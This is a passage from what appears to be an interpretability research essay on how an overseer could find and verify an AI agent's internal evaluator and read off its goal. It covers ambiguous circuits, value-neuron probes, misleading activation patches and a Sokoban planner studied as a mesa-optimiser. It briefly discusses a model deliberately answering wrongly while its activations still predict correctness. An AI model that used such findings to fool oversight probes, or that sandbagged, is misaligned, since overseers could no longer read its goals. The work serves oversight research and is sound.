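If an overseer finds a circuit that reproduces the agent's choices perfectly, another circuit in the same network might do so just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and calculated XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

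They found 85 circuits that calculated XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to explain each circuit as a combination of simple logical operations such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 valid explanations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network whose activations matched the algorithms' steps, even under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

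As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

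These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, since two circuits count as different if one has a single extra connection. But Chen and colleagues found very different circuits for IOI in GPT-2. Two of them, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, were each 100% accurate on their own but shared only 96 edges. When the researchers ran the search 20 times, penalising overlap with earlier results, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, 20 of 6,560 did.

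The 11 shared edges alone gave over 90% accuracy. However, when Chen and colleagues treated IOI's two sentence patterns as separate tasks, they could find accurate circuits that avoided the three most important edges. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid mechanisms for a task.

Makou and colleagues are more reluctant to call such circuits different mechanisms. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that involves copying an earlier token in a sequence, using common tokens for some and rare ones for others. Edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to come mostly from how the search selects among almost equally useful edges.

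They also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy. It keeps every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including connections that the method rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections. An overseer who tested a candidate evaluator this way might also be testing much of the surrounding network.

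If several circuits in a network compute the same function, it doesn't matter much which one the overseer uses to read the target, because they all have the same maximisers. But candidate circuits may agree only on the inputs used to find them. For example, V and V′ give identical scores whenever the star is in the corner. If a network contained circuits for both, a discovery method that used only those mazes could return either. The overseer should therefore compare the candidates on outcomes that weren't used to find them.

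## Confirming that the subnetwork evaluates outcomes

After locating a candidate subnetwork, the overseer needs evidence that its outputs are scores of outcomes, and that the agent chooses between plans by comparing those scores, before reading a target from it. Most of this evidence has to come from situations in which the agent can safely act, because the overseer has to compare the scores with real choices. If the scores and choices agree, the overseer can use the scores to predict what the agent would choose in situations where letting it act would be risky.

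### What an evaluator has to do

The overseer would have a good case if all of the following were true:

1. The outputs rank outcomes in the same order as the agent's choices do.
2. When the overseer swaps the scores of two plans, the agent swaps its choice.
3. The scores depend on the predicted outcome of each plan, not only on the present state.
4. The overseer knows whether the agent prefers high scores or low ones.
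5. The first four still hold in situations that the overseer did not use to find the subnetwork.

Suppose the mouse in the hand-built maze planner is at (1,1), the star is at (2,3), and the planner considers only two plans. Going right once and up twice ends on the star and scores 0. Going right three times ends at (4,1) and scores −4. The mouse takes the first plan. If the overseer swaps the two scores just before the selection rule reads them, the mouse goes right three times instead.

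A swap is more informative than an ablation. The selection rule still receives a 0 and a −4, so the swap doesn't put the network in a state it would never normally enter. The overseer can also predict which plan the agent will switch to. When there are more than two plans, swapping the scores of two losing plans should not change the agent's choice.

A planner that minimises the cost C would also switch plans after a swap, so a swap doesn't reveal the sign. To find the sign, the overseer can add 5 to the rejected plan's score. If the planner maximises V, the score rises from −4 to 1 and the planner chooses that plan, but if it minimises C, the score rises from 4 to 9 and the planner rejects the plan again.

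The third condition excludes components that only register how well things are going now. The mouse's present position at (1,1) scores −3 whichever plan it is considering, so a component that always outputs that score can't help the mouse choose between plans. The condition also excludes habits, in which a network attaches a number to an action without predicting where the action leads. If the overseer puts a wall immediately to the right of the mouse, where no training maze had one, going right three times will leave the mouse at (1,1). The planner's score for that plan should then rise from −4 to −3, while a habit's number would stay the same.

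The last condition is needed to distinguish functions such as V and V′, which agree while the star is in the top right corner. The order in the first condition must also come from the agent's own choices. The expected-ordering tests on the Crafter critic instead took the order from the rules of the game. That was reasonable for finding out what the critic had learned, but it would not identify an unknown target.

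### Quantities that resemble evaluations

A component's output may correlate with the quality of outcomes because it represents something else that usually accompanies good outcomes. The table lists five such quantities, each with a comparison that distinguishes it from an evaluation.

| Rival | What the overseer compares | What an evaluation does | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A certain prize of 1 and an even chance of 10 | Is higher for the gamble, if the agent takes it | Is higher for the certain prize |
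| Distance | A small prize and a large one, equally far away | Is higher for the prize that the agent prefers | Stays the same |
| Time remaining | Good and bad plans of equal length, from the same moment | Differs between the plans | Stays the same |
| Salience | Something the agent seeks and something it avoids | Is high for one and low for the other | Is high for both |
| Action preference | Two options, before and after both improve equally | Rises for both | Stays the same |

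Confidence can also mean how sure the agent is that it has picked the best plan. Two excellent plans that are equally good should both score highly, but the agent should have little confidence in its choice between them.

Sometimes the evaluation is itself a distance, as in the hand-built planner, where V is minus the distance to the star. Comparing outputs can't distinguish the evaluation from a distance measurement in that case. The swap test shows that the planner uses this number to choose. Another network might compute the same distance only to work out how many moves it needs.

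Time remaining is a likely alternative explanation in any task where the agent collects rewards as it goes. The Crafter critic's predictions fell over an episode as the agent ran out of achievements, so a unit that counted steps would have correlated with them. Salience, meaning how much something stands out, is hard to rule out if the task contains nothing bad, so a game with both diamonds and lava would be a better test than a maze with only a star to find.

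Action preference is the hardest to rule out because it matches the agent's choices by definition. Swapping the preferences for two actions would also swap the choice. So the overseer has to rely on the third condition, and on making both options better or worse together.

Another useful test changes what an outcome is worth but not how it looks. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* reviews ideas about the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. It describes neurons there that respond to an odour linked with a particular juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. An overseer could run a similar test in Crafter, where only the first diamond in an episode earns a reward. If the subnetwork evaluates outcomes, its output should be lower for a second diamond, although both look the same.

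### Value neurons in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) claim to have found "value neurons", a small set of activations that represent a language model's expectation of success. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its results.

They gave models problems, mostly in mathematics, and assigned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then trained a small non-linear probe on one layer's activations to predict this reward at every point in the model's response. The probe learned by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the next one and the last prediction towards the actual reward. If V(sₜ) is the probe's prediction after t tokens and T is the last token, its errors are:

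δₜ = γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) before the last token

δ_T = r − V(s_T) at the last token

Training minimises the sum of squared errors. The discount factor was 0.99999, so an early prediction of 0.4 followed by one of 0.7 would move up towards 0.7.

To test the probe, the researchers looked at its prediction before the model started its answer. They measured how often the probe gave a higher value to a problem the model went on to solve than to one it went on to fail. Random guessing would score 50%. They then removed the probe's inputs with the smallest weights, without retraining it. Its accuracy stayed roughly constant, and sometimes improved slightly, even when it used less than 1% of the neurons in a layer.

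The most striking results come from ablation. A version of Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on maths, solves 75.2% of the problems in a set called MATH500. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero, and compared this with zeroing a random 1%:

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
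| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

They also zeroed four kinds of component that earlier researchers had singled out, for example because of very large activations. In layer 2, zeroing the most damaging of these kinds lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons.

These results show that the model depends on the neurons, but not what the neurons do. A model that had lost only its ability to identify promising approaches should still solve some easy problems, so an accuracy of 1.2% looks more like general damage. Zeroing may also have removed a nearly constant signal, as it did with the neurons that Yavuz studied. Replacing the value neurons' activations with those from other problems would test this.

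Xu and colleagues conclude that the neurons are specifically tied to reward signals. Comparing maths with factual recall can help test this, since a model that still recalls facts is not broken altogether. But a maths solution has many steps that depend on one another, whereas recalling a fact may take only one. If ablating the neurons caused a mistake in 1% of steps, a 200-step solution would be free of mistakes only about 13% of the time, compared with 99% for a single step. A large difference in accuracy between the tasks could therefore be due to their length.

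The researchers call their interventions preliminary. They leave two possible confounds for future work: large activations, and whether the probe picks out the same neurons when the model generates its answers again. They also say that an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results.

The researchers also have not ruled out that the value neurons represent the model's confidence. They propose using the neurons to estimate confidence, and compare them with simpler methods on four models and two sets of problems. The neurons scored 0.67 on average, where 0.5 is chance, while question length alone scored 0.62. On the smallest model, question length did better on both sets. The neurons may largely reflect how hard a problem looks.

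### Predicting success is not the same as aiming at it

Even if further tests showed that the value neurons predict correct answers rather than something simpler, this wouldn't show that the model aims at correct answers, because the researchers chose the reward that the probe learned to predict.

The maze planner with V′ always sends the mouse to the top right corner, and the star has no effect on the scores that the planner uses. An experimenter who wrongly thinks the mouse is looking for the star could give a reward of 1 whenever it ends on the star, and train a probe to predict this reward from the planner's activations. The probe could be right every time, because the mouse reaches the star exactly when the star is in the corner, and the star's position is in the activations. Ablations might also seem to confirm the result, because damaging the units that track the mouse's own position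 would stop it from reaching the star.

The probe would work just as well if the model had the opposite goal. If V predicts the probability of a correct answer, then 1 − V predicts the probability of a wrong one with the same accuracy and from the same neurons. A model that was deliberately getting some answers wrong could have activations that predicted very well whether it would answer correctly. Only the way it uses the prediction could distinguish it from a model that was trying to answer correctly.

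Xu and colleagues found that about 44% of the top 1% of value neurons were the same before and after reinforcement learning, compared with 1% expected by chance. Much of the information therefore existed before this training, which rewarded the model for correct answers. It could have come from learning to predict text, since representing a problem's difficulty helps with prediction.

The researchers also looked for "dopamine neurons", which follow the errors δ rather than the values. They had a program generate four possible next paragraphs at each point in a solution, score them with a probe trained on these errors, and keep the best. Across three models, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program picked a paragraph at random. So the activations contain information useful for choosing between continuations, although here the program makes the comparison rather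 than the model.

A better test would be to find a point where the model chooses between two continuations by itself, swap the value neurons' activations between them, and see whether the model's choice changes. The overseer would also need cases in which the experimenters' reward and other possible targets favor different answers, such as a question where the user insists on a wrong answer. If the subnetwork's output rises when the model is about to agree with that user, it isn't tracking correctness.

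### False positives for action values

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem. Many have reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode action-values, the rewards an animal expects from each available action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argue in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* that the methods behind these reports could not establish this.

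In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions. Each pays off with a certain probability, which changes from one block of trials to the next. Researchers estimate the animal's action-values by fitting a learning rule to its choices:

new Q = old Q + α(R − old Q)

R is the reward the animal has just received for an action, Q is the estimated value of that action, and α controls how fast the estimate changes. A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if its firing is significantly correlated with the Q of exactly one action. Several prominent studies found that between 10% and 40% of striatal neurons met this standard.

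Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. The standard method classified 42% of them as action-value neurons. It also detected 42% of simulated neurons that did encode an action-value, so passing the test did not distinguish one kind from the other. Real neurons from unrelated experiments also passed, including 36% of those from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of those from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

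The method fails because it treats every trial as independent evidence. Action-values change slowly as the animal learns, and firing rates often drift slowly too, so the two can easily rise and fall together by chance. Recording more trials doesn't solve the problem, since just as many neurons wrongly passed the test when the researchers doubled the number of blocks.

They propose comparing a neuron's correlation with the action-values from its own session against its correlations with those from other sessions. Drifting neurons then pass only at the rate expected by chance. When they applied this test to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. The stricter test also misses more real action-value neurons, detecting only 29% of the simulated ones, but that loss is probably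 too small to explain the fall.

An overseer faces the same risk, because consecutive steps in an episode are far from independent. Ten thousand steps from one episode may provide much less evidence than one step from each of ten thousand episodes. The overseer can use the same remedy by pairing a component's activations from one episode with the scores from another at the same step. If the component only tracks time, its activations will correlate about as well with the other episode's scores as with the scores from their own episode.

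The second error that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein describe is mistaking neurons that encode action preference for neurons that encode action value. They simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing each action directly, without estimating how much reward either will bring. Of the neurons that encoded this probability, 38% were classified as action-value neurons, compared with 9.5% expected by chance. A preference for action 1 should rise with the value of action 1 and fall with the value of action 2. But neurons are noisy, so often only one of these correlations is significant, and researchers wrongly conclude that the other doesn't exist.

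To separate the two, they use the sum and the difference of the action-values. Their reward probabilities show how this works:

| Condition | Action 1 | Action 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The sum and difference of the two action-values are uncorrelated here, as they always are when the two values vary by the same amount. A preference depends only on the difference, but the value of action 1 depends on both, because it is half the sum plus half the difference. The researchers mixed the conditions at random to avoid slow drift, and tested the neurons only after learning. In these simulations, 32% of action-value neurons passed both tests, as did 5% of preference neurons and 0.2% of drifting neurons.

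They acknowledge that no analysis can exclude every alternative. For example, a neuron might encode the ratio of the two values, or the probability that an action is the better one. They claim only that nobody had shown that the striatum has action-values, not that it lacks them.

Other researchers have since defended the claim, including Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons. This intervention supports the idea that such signals come from learning about rewards better than a correlation would. To show that the mice choose by comparing these signals, an experimenter would have to alter the signals themselves and predict the new choice.

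### Whether brains choose by computing values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, go further and argue that brains may usually choose without computing values. They use "value" to mean a number for an item's worth on a single scale that covers every kind of good. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they need to, but doubt that people make most choices this way.

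Hayden and Niv point out that supposed value signals only correlate with value, and so might represent attention, action plans, preference or vigour, meaning how energetically an animal acts. Behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because people may consistently choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no set of fixed scores can produce. Hayden and Niv warn that explaining this pattern by letting an item's value change with what the person has just seen or chosen makes the idea of value circular, because a value that can depend on anything recent can explain any choice.

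An overseer can test with little effort whether one fixed evaluation function could explain an agent's choices, by offering it outcomes in pairs and looking for cycles. If a candidate evaluator fits those choices only when its scores depend arbitrarily on the context, the overseer can learn very little from its highest-scoring outcome.

However, a lack of cycles doesn't show that the agent uses scores. Hayden and Niv discuss the priority heuristic, a rule that compares options on one feature and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't decide between them. A mouse could use a simple version by rejecting any plan that ends near lava, then taking the shortest of the rest. A score that subtracted 100 points for ending near lava and one point for each move would give the same choices in a small maze. The overseer could describe the mouse's choices with that score, even though no unit in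 the mouse's network would compute it.

Hayden and Niv's alternative is that brains learn directly which actions to take, much like the reflexes that may drive the Craftax agent.

Defenders of value signals rely on causal evidence, mostly from the orbitofrontal cortex. According to *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, cells there encode the values of the goods offered to an animal and of the good it chooses, and variation in their activity correlates with variation in its choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that electrically stimulating the region can bias choices, but that damaging or inactivating it has had conflicting effects. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* states its main result in its title.

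These findings could all be correct. Stimulation might bias a choice by disturbing regions that receive signals from the orbitofrontal cortex, and inactivation might have no effect because another region takes over. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?* that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose value they have experienced directly. If its core function is to make predictions rather than signal values, it would be more like a world model than an evaluator.

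An overseer has better tools than a neuroscientist: an overseer can record every unit in a network, rerun the same situation exactly, and swap two activations without disturbing anything else. Even so, an intervention can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason.

### Interventions that create their own effect

A network may encode a score as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many activations, rather than in a single unit. To swap such a score, the overseer changes the activations only along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change behaviour as expected even when the network doesn't normally use that direction.

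Suppose the overseer copies a value from run A into run B. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p be the amount of each run's activations that lies along it. The new activations are:

patched B = B + (p_A − p_B)v

A hypothetical layer has two units, x and y. Unit x is 1 when the star is to the right of the mouse and −1 when it is to the left, but nothing later in the network uses x. Unit y would push the mouse to the right if it were positive, but it is 0 in every normal run. The signal that decides the move, w, bypasses this layer. The value of w is 0.5 when the star is on the right and −0.5 when it is on the left, and the mouse goes right if w + y is positive.

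The overseer tests the direction that combines x and y equally, which is (1, 1)/√2. Copying from the first run into the second adds 1 to both units:

| Run | x | y | w | w + y | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Right |
| Star on the left | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Left |
| Star on the left, patched | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Right |

The patch reverses the move by turning a difference in x that the network ignores into a signal in y that the network never normally produces. The overseer might see the reversal and wrongly conclude that this layer controls where the mouse goes. Testing more mazes would not expose the mistake, because the patch works for every pair like this one.

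Copying the whole layer does expose it. With x at 1 and y at 0, w + y is still −0.5 and the mouse still goes left. An overseer should therefore be suspicious when patching one direction changes a choice but patching the whole layer doesn't. The overseer can also split the direction into the part that later layers can read and the part they can't, then patch each alone. In this example, neither part has any effect on its own.

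Makelov and colleagues searched a language model doing the indirect object identification task for directions whose patching changes the output. They found a direction of this kind in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little. They argue that similar directions probably exist in many layers between two communicating components. An overseer who searches for a direction that swaps an agent's choices may well find one where there is no evaluator. They don't reject the technique altogether. In the same model, they found another direction that did carry the relevant information, and confirmed this with further experiments on how the model used it.

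A defender of the original reading could say that the two-unit layer encodes the star's side twice and that the two effects cancel, since y is half of (x + y) minus half of (x − y). Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel perfectly. The overseer doesn't have to decide between the descriptions, because the layer has no net effect on ordinary choices under either one. Finding its highest-scoring input would therefore not reveal where the mouse will go.

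### Maps that do the work themselves

To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, the overseer needs a map from the network's activations to the quantities in that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that sufficiently flexible maps can match a network to almost any algorithm, so a successful match is much less informative.

To see why, suppose an overseer makes the extreme claim that the image of the maze already contains the scores of the mouse's plans before the network has processed it. Their map takes the image, finds the mouse and the star, predicts where each plan leads, and calculates V. To change the scores, they replace the image with one for which the map gives the scores they want. The mouse then behaves as predicted every time, but only because the map contains a complete planner. The map could just as well calculate the steps of a different algorithm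 that led to the same moves.

Requiring the map to be linear prevents this but, as with probes, could make the overseer miss a real evaluator. The overseer can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and to the raw observation. If the map finds scores in both as well as it does in the subnetwork, the scoring probably happens in the map. The probe that found Leela's third move passed the check against an untrained network, while the probes for the Craftax agent's goals failed the check against the raw observation.

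## A worked case: the network that learned to plan in Sokoban

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Mohammad Taufeeque, Aaron Tucker, Adam Gleave and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI, gives the fullest account of a learned planner. It traces how a Sokoban-playing network chooses its moves, in places down to individual weights. An overseer can therefore ask where this network scores its options, and whether those scores would reveal its target.

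### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target square. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. The levels in this research have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8×8 squares.

The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. If it solves a four-box level in 30 steps without pushing a box off a target, it earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. A 50-step solution to the same level earns 9, so the reward favours short solutions.

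The network follows a 2019 DeepMind design, with about 1.29 million parameters and no built-in world model or search program. It has three layers of 32 channels, each with one activation for every square of the board. The layers run three times per move, and their activations carry over to the next move. Each layer updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new activation from the old activations on that square and its neighbours. A small conventional network then turns the result into an action and a critic's estimate of the value.

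The network's behaviour still suggests planning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that it solved an extra 4.7% of levels if they made it wait six steps before its first move. The network had also learned to give itself more time by walking in a circle without touching a box. It did this sometimes, usually at the start of a level, even though every step carried a penalty of 0.1. Making it wait six steps first removed about three quarters of these early circles.

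### Probing for planned moves

Benefiting from extra time doesn't prove that a network plans, so researchers also examined internal activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied another network of the same design, which they had trained for 250 million steps. They used linear probes that each read one layer's 32 activations for a single square. Some probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Others predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where.

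For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four push directions. Probes that were given only the contents of the square scored 0.31 for pushes to the right and 0 for the other three.

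The researchers then used the probes to change the agent's plans. In 200 levels with a short and a long route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for a suitable move to the start of the long one. At the third layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

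The network therefore represents its future moves and acts on them. Bush and colleagues also require a planner to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, and their evidence for this is qualitative. They show boards on which the decoded plan starts with an infeasible route, then either switches to a longer route that works or sends a box to a different target. These examples don't establish what caused the plan to change.

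Taufeeque and colleagues looked for this in their own network. They distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of intended actions, from a search algorithm, which considers many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Their probes gave what they consider conclusive evidence of a plan but very little evidence of search. They did not find the network representing two plans at once, or any values for choosing between them.

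The researchers tested each probe by making the smallest change to the activations that would alter its prediction, then checking whether the agent followed the new prediction.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average success of edits | Success with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 0.86 | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction of the agent's next move | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
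| Which box the agent will move next | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The two success rates for box pushes differ because the agent usually doesn't follow an edit that would trap a box against a wall. The last column therefore counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives works. The researchers suggest that scores for the agent's own moves are low because the network plans mainly in terms of boxes, and relies on its plan for the agent's movements only when the plan for the boxes doesn't determine them. In a level with two equally good routes to a single box, one edit to the agent's planned direction did determine which way it went.

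The last row should worry an overseer. A representation of which target square comes next sounds like the agent's goal, and a probe can partly read it, but editing it hardly affects what the agent does. (The higher success rates that Bush and colleagues report come from a different network and from levels built to have two workable routes, so they aren't directly comparable.)

### How the network builds a route

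The FAR AI team found that they could often read the network without probes. Four single channels in the last layer predicted the next action about as well as trained probes did, with F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.92. The team then inspected all 96 channels and gave the name "path channels" to those that store future moves. In a path channel for pushes to the right, a high activation on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others the ten to fifty after that, so the network can plan to push a box right from a square now and down from the same square later.

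The network has 59 channels that carry information about plans. When the researchers interfered with what these channels stored, the network's success rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Interfering with the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Interfering with a random 37 of the planning channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the gap.

The network builds a route from both ends. Kernels that read the board activate squares leading away from each box and squares leading up to each target. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these partial routes one square at a time. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an open row and a target is in column 6, so the box needs four pushes to the right, from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In a simplified version, the channel for pushes to the right starts with column 2 active because of the box and column 5 active because of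 the target. One extension from each end adds columns 3 and 4, which completes the route.

These kernels act as a world model, because they encode where a box will be after a push. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so a route continues straight until something stops it. This bias is sensible in Sokoban, because an agent must take at least two steps to reach another side of a box before pushing it in a new direction.

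Routes stop at walls and targets because these squares add negative values to the path channels. These values also let the network abandon a bad route. On one large test level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The negative activation there spread back towards the junction, weakening the route, and the other branch grew until it met the route fragment coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

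They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative square. Making that square positive kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. They say this is because negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as settling competition between routes and avoiding pushes that would trap a box.

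The short-term channels compete by inhibition, so if two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other and soon only the stronger remains active. The researchers built a level in which a box could go down first or right first. Both routes started with similar activations, but within two steps only one was still active. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels don't compete in this way, so they can hold a later plan without disturbing the present one.

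Once the boxes have routes, the network copies the planned pushes into channels for the agent's moves, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Other channels select the next move. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most also developed the same competition.

### Whether the path activations are values

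This mechanism contains much of what the 2024 probes missed. The network represents alternatives, passes information about dead ends back to earlier choices, and keeps the stronger option. The researchers argue that the path activations therefore work like a value function. The title of an earlier version of their paper referred to a value function, but the published title and abstract do not. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim only "sort of a value function".

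The activations most closely resemble a Q-function, since each belongs to an action in a particular situation, such as pushing a box to the right from a given square, and they determine which action is chosen. But a Q-function predicts a sum of rewards, and these activations leave out part of the reward. According to the researchers, they don't capture the length of a plan at all, although every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1.

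The evidence for this comes from a level with one box and two routes to the target, 7 and 13 squares long. The researchers set the network's initial activations to represent both routes except for the last two squares of each. The network extended both routes to the target and chose the longer one because its final stretch had a higher activation. The longer route takes at least six more steps, which reduces the agent's reward by at least 0.6. When the researchers left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network chose the short one.

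In ordinary play the network usually takes short routes. When two routes compete, it starts with neither drawn, and a kernel can extend a route by only one square at a time. If a route grows from both ends at that speed, a 7-square route is complete after about four extensions and a 13-square route after about seven. By the time the longer route could be complete, the shorter one has usually suppressed it. The preference for short routes comes from how the search runs, since the scores it compares do not favor them.

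An overseer who read only the scores would therefore miss the agent's reliable preference for short routes. Suppose they extracted the path activations and used them to rank finished routes in a separate search program. If the researchers are right about plan length, that program would not favour a route of 7 squares over one of 13. The preference may be a side effect of the search rather than part of the target, but training penalised every step, so it favoured networks whose search had this side effect. Either way, an overseer needs to know about the preference to predict which route the agent will take.

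The procedure of finding an evaluator and searching for its maximiser also has a more basic problem, though this is inferred from the mechanism rather than from an experiment on the network. The path activations are spread over many channels and every square of the board, and each scores one push in one place, so no single output scores a finished outcome. An overseer who searched for the board that most strongly activates the channel for pushes to the right on one square would find a board where a box on that square is about to move right. The overseer would learn one step in a plan, but not the agent's target square for the box.

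Adding up all the path activations would probably make things worse. A board with long routes left to complete has many active squares, while a solved board has none because no pushes remain. The total would therefore be highest for a board with a lot of work left and lowest for the solved board the agent is trying to reach.

The target is easier to find in the kernels that start and stop the routes. Routes grow backwards from target squares, and negative values keep them from continuing past those squares. An overseer who understood these kernels could conclude that the network tries to bring boxes to targets, even without finding a score that is highest when it succeeds. Unlike Colognese's maze planner, whose evaluation function contains the whole target, this network has some of its target in the kernels that respond to target squares and some in the speed and direction in which routes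 grow.

### What the critic measures

One of the network's outputs, the critic, scores the whole situation. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the critic's output from all of a layer's activations, and these explained 97.7% to 99.7% of its variation, depending on the layer. Probes given only each channel's average over the board still explained 95.2% to 99.5%. The critic's estimate therefore depends mostly on how much activity each channel contains and hardly at all on where that activity is.

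The researchers think the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels. That count would predict the reward well, because the boxes still to be placed add a fixed amount and each remaining step subtracts 0.1. Probes on single squares explained only 41.0% to 79.2% of the variation. The researchers looked for evidence that those probes were detecting the values of different plans and found none.

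As with the Crafter critic, a search for the highest-value state would favour an easy level with every box still to place over a finished one. If we ignore discounting, a new level that takes 10 steps to solve is worth 14 − 1 = 13, while a level one push from completion is worth 1 + 10 − 0.1 = 10.9.

The network also doesn't appear to need its critic to choose moves. The researchers replaced the small final network, which produces both the action and the critic's estimate. The replacement was a rule with only seven adjustable numbers that combines next-action predictions from across the board. This let the agent play on boards of any size. It solved 180 of 482 levels that were no larger than its training levels in either dimension, and 59 of 480 that were larger in both. So the network plans and chooses between routes before the critic's output is computed, and that output at most reflects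 the result.

### Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser

The FAR AI team present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser, and it fits that description well when planning the route of a single box. It develops competing routes, discards those that hit walls, and keeps the one with the strongest activation. Interventions on walls and on competing channels support each part of this account.

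It is debatable whether the network has the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues require. It represents the target squares, and some of its activations determine which route it chooses, but no one has yet shown that any part of it represents "all four boxes on targets" as something to maximise. The criterion it applies to routes is closer to "connects to a target soonest and most strongly".

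The network's goals may also be too narrow for us to learn much from it about more capable systems. The Sokoban research grew out of work on a smaller maze-solving network, described in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. That network could find a path between any two points. Its author calls it "technically a learned optimizer" but not very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimisers, because it could optimise for so few goals. The Sokoban network is much more sophisticated, but it has only been shown to connect boxes with targets.

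The largest gap in the account is how the routes of different boxes fit together, which is much of what makes Sokoban hard. The FAR AI team can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. They also report that moving the agent one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

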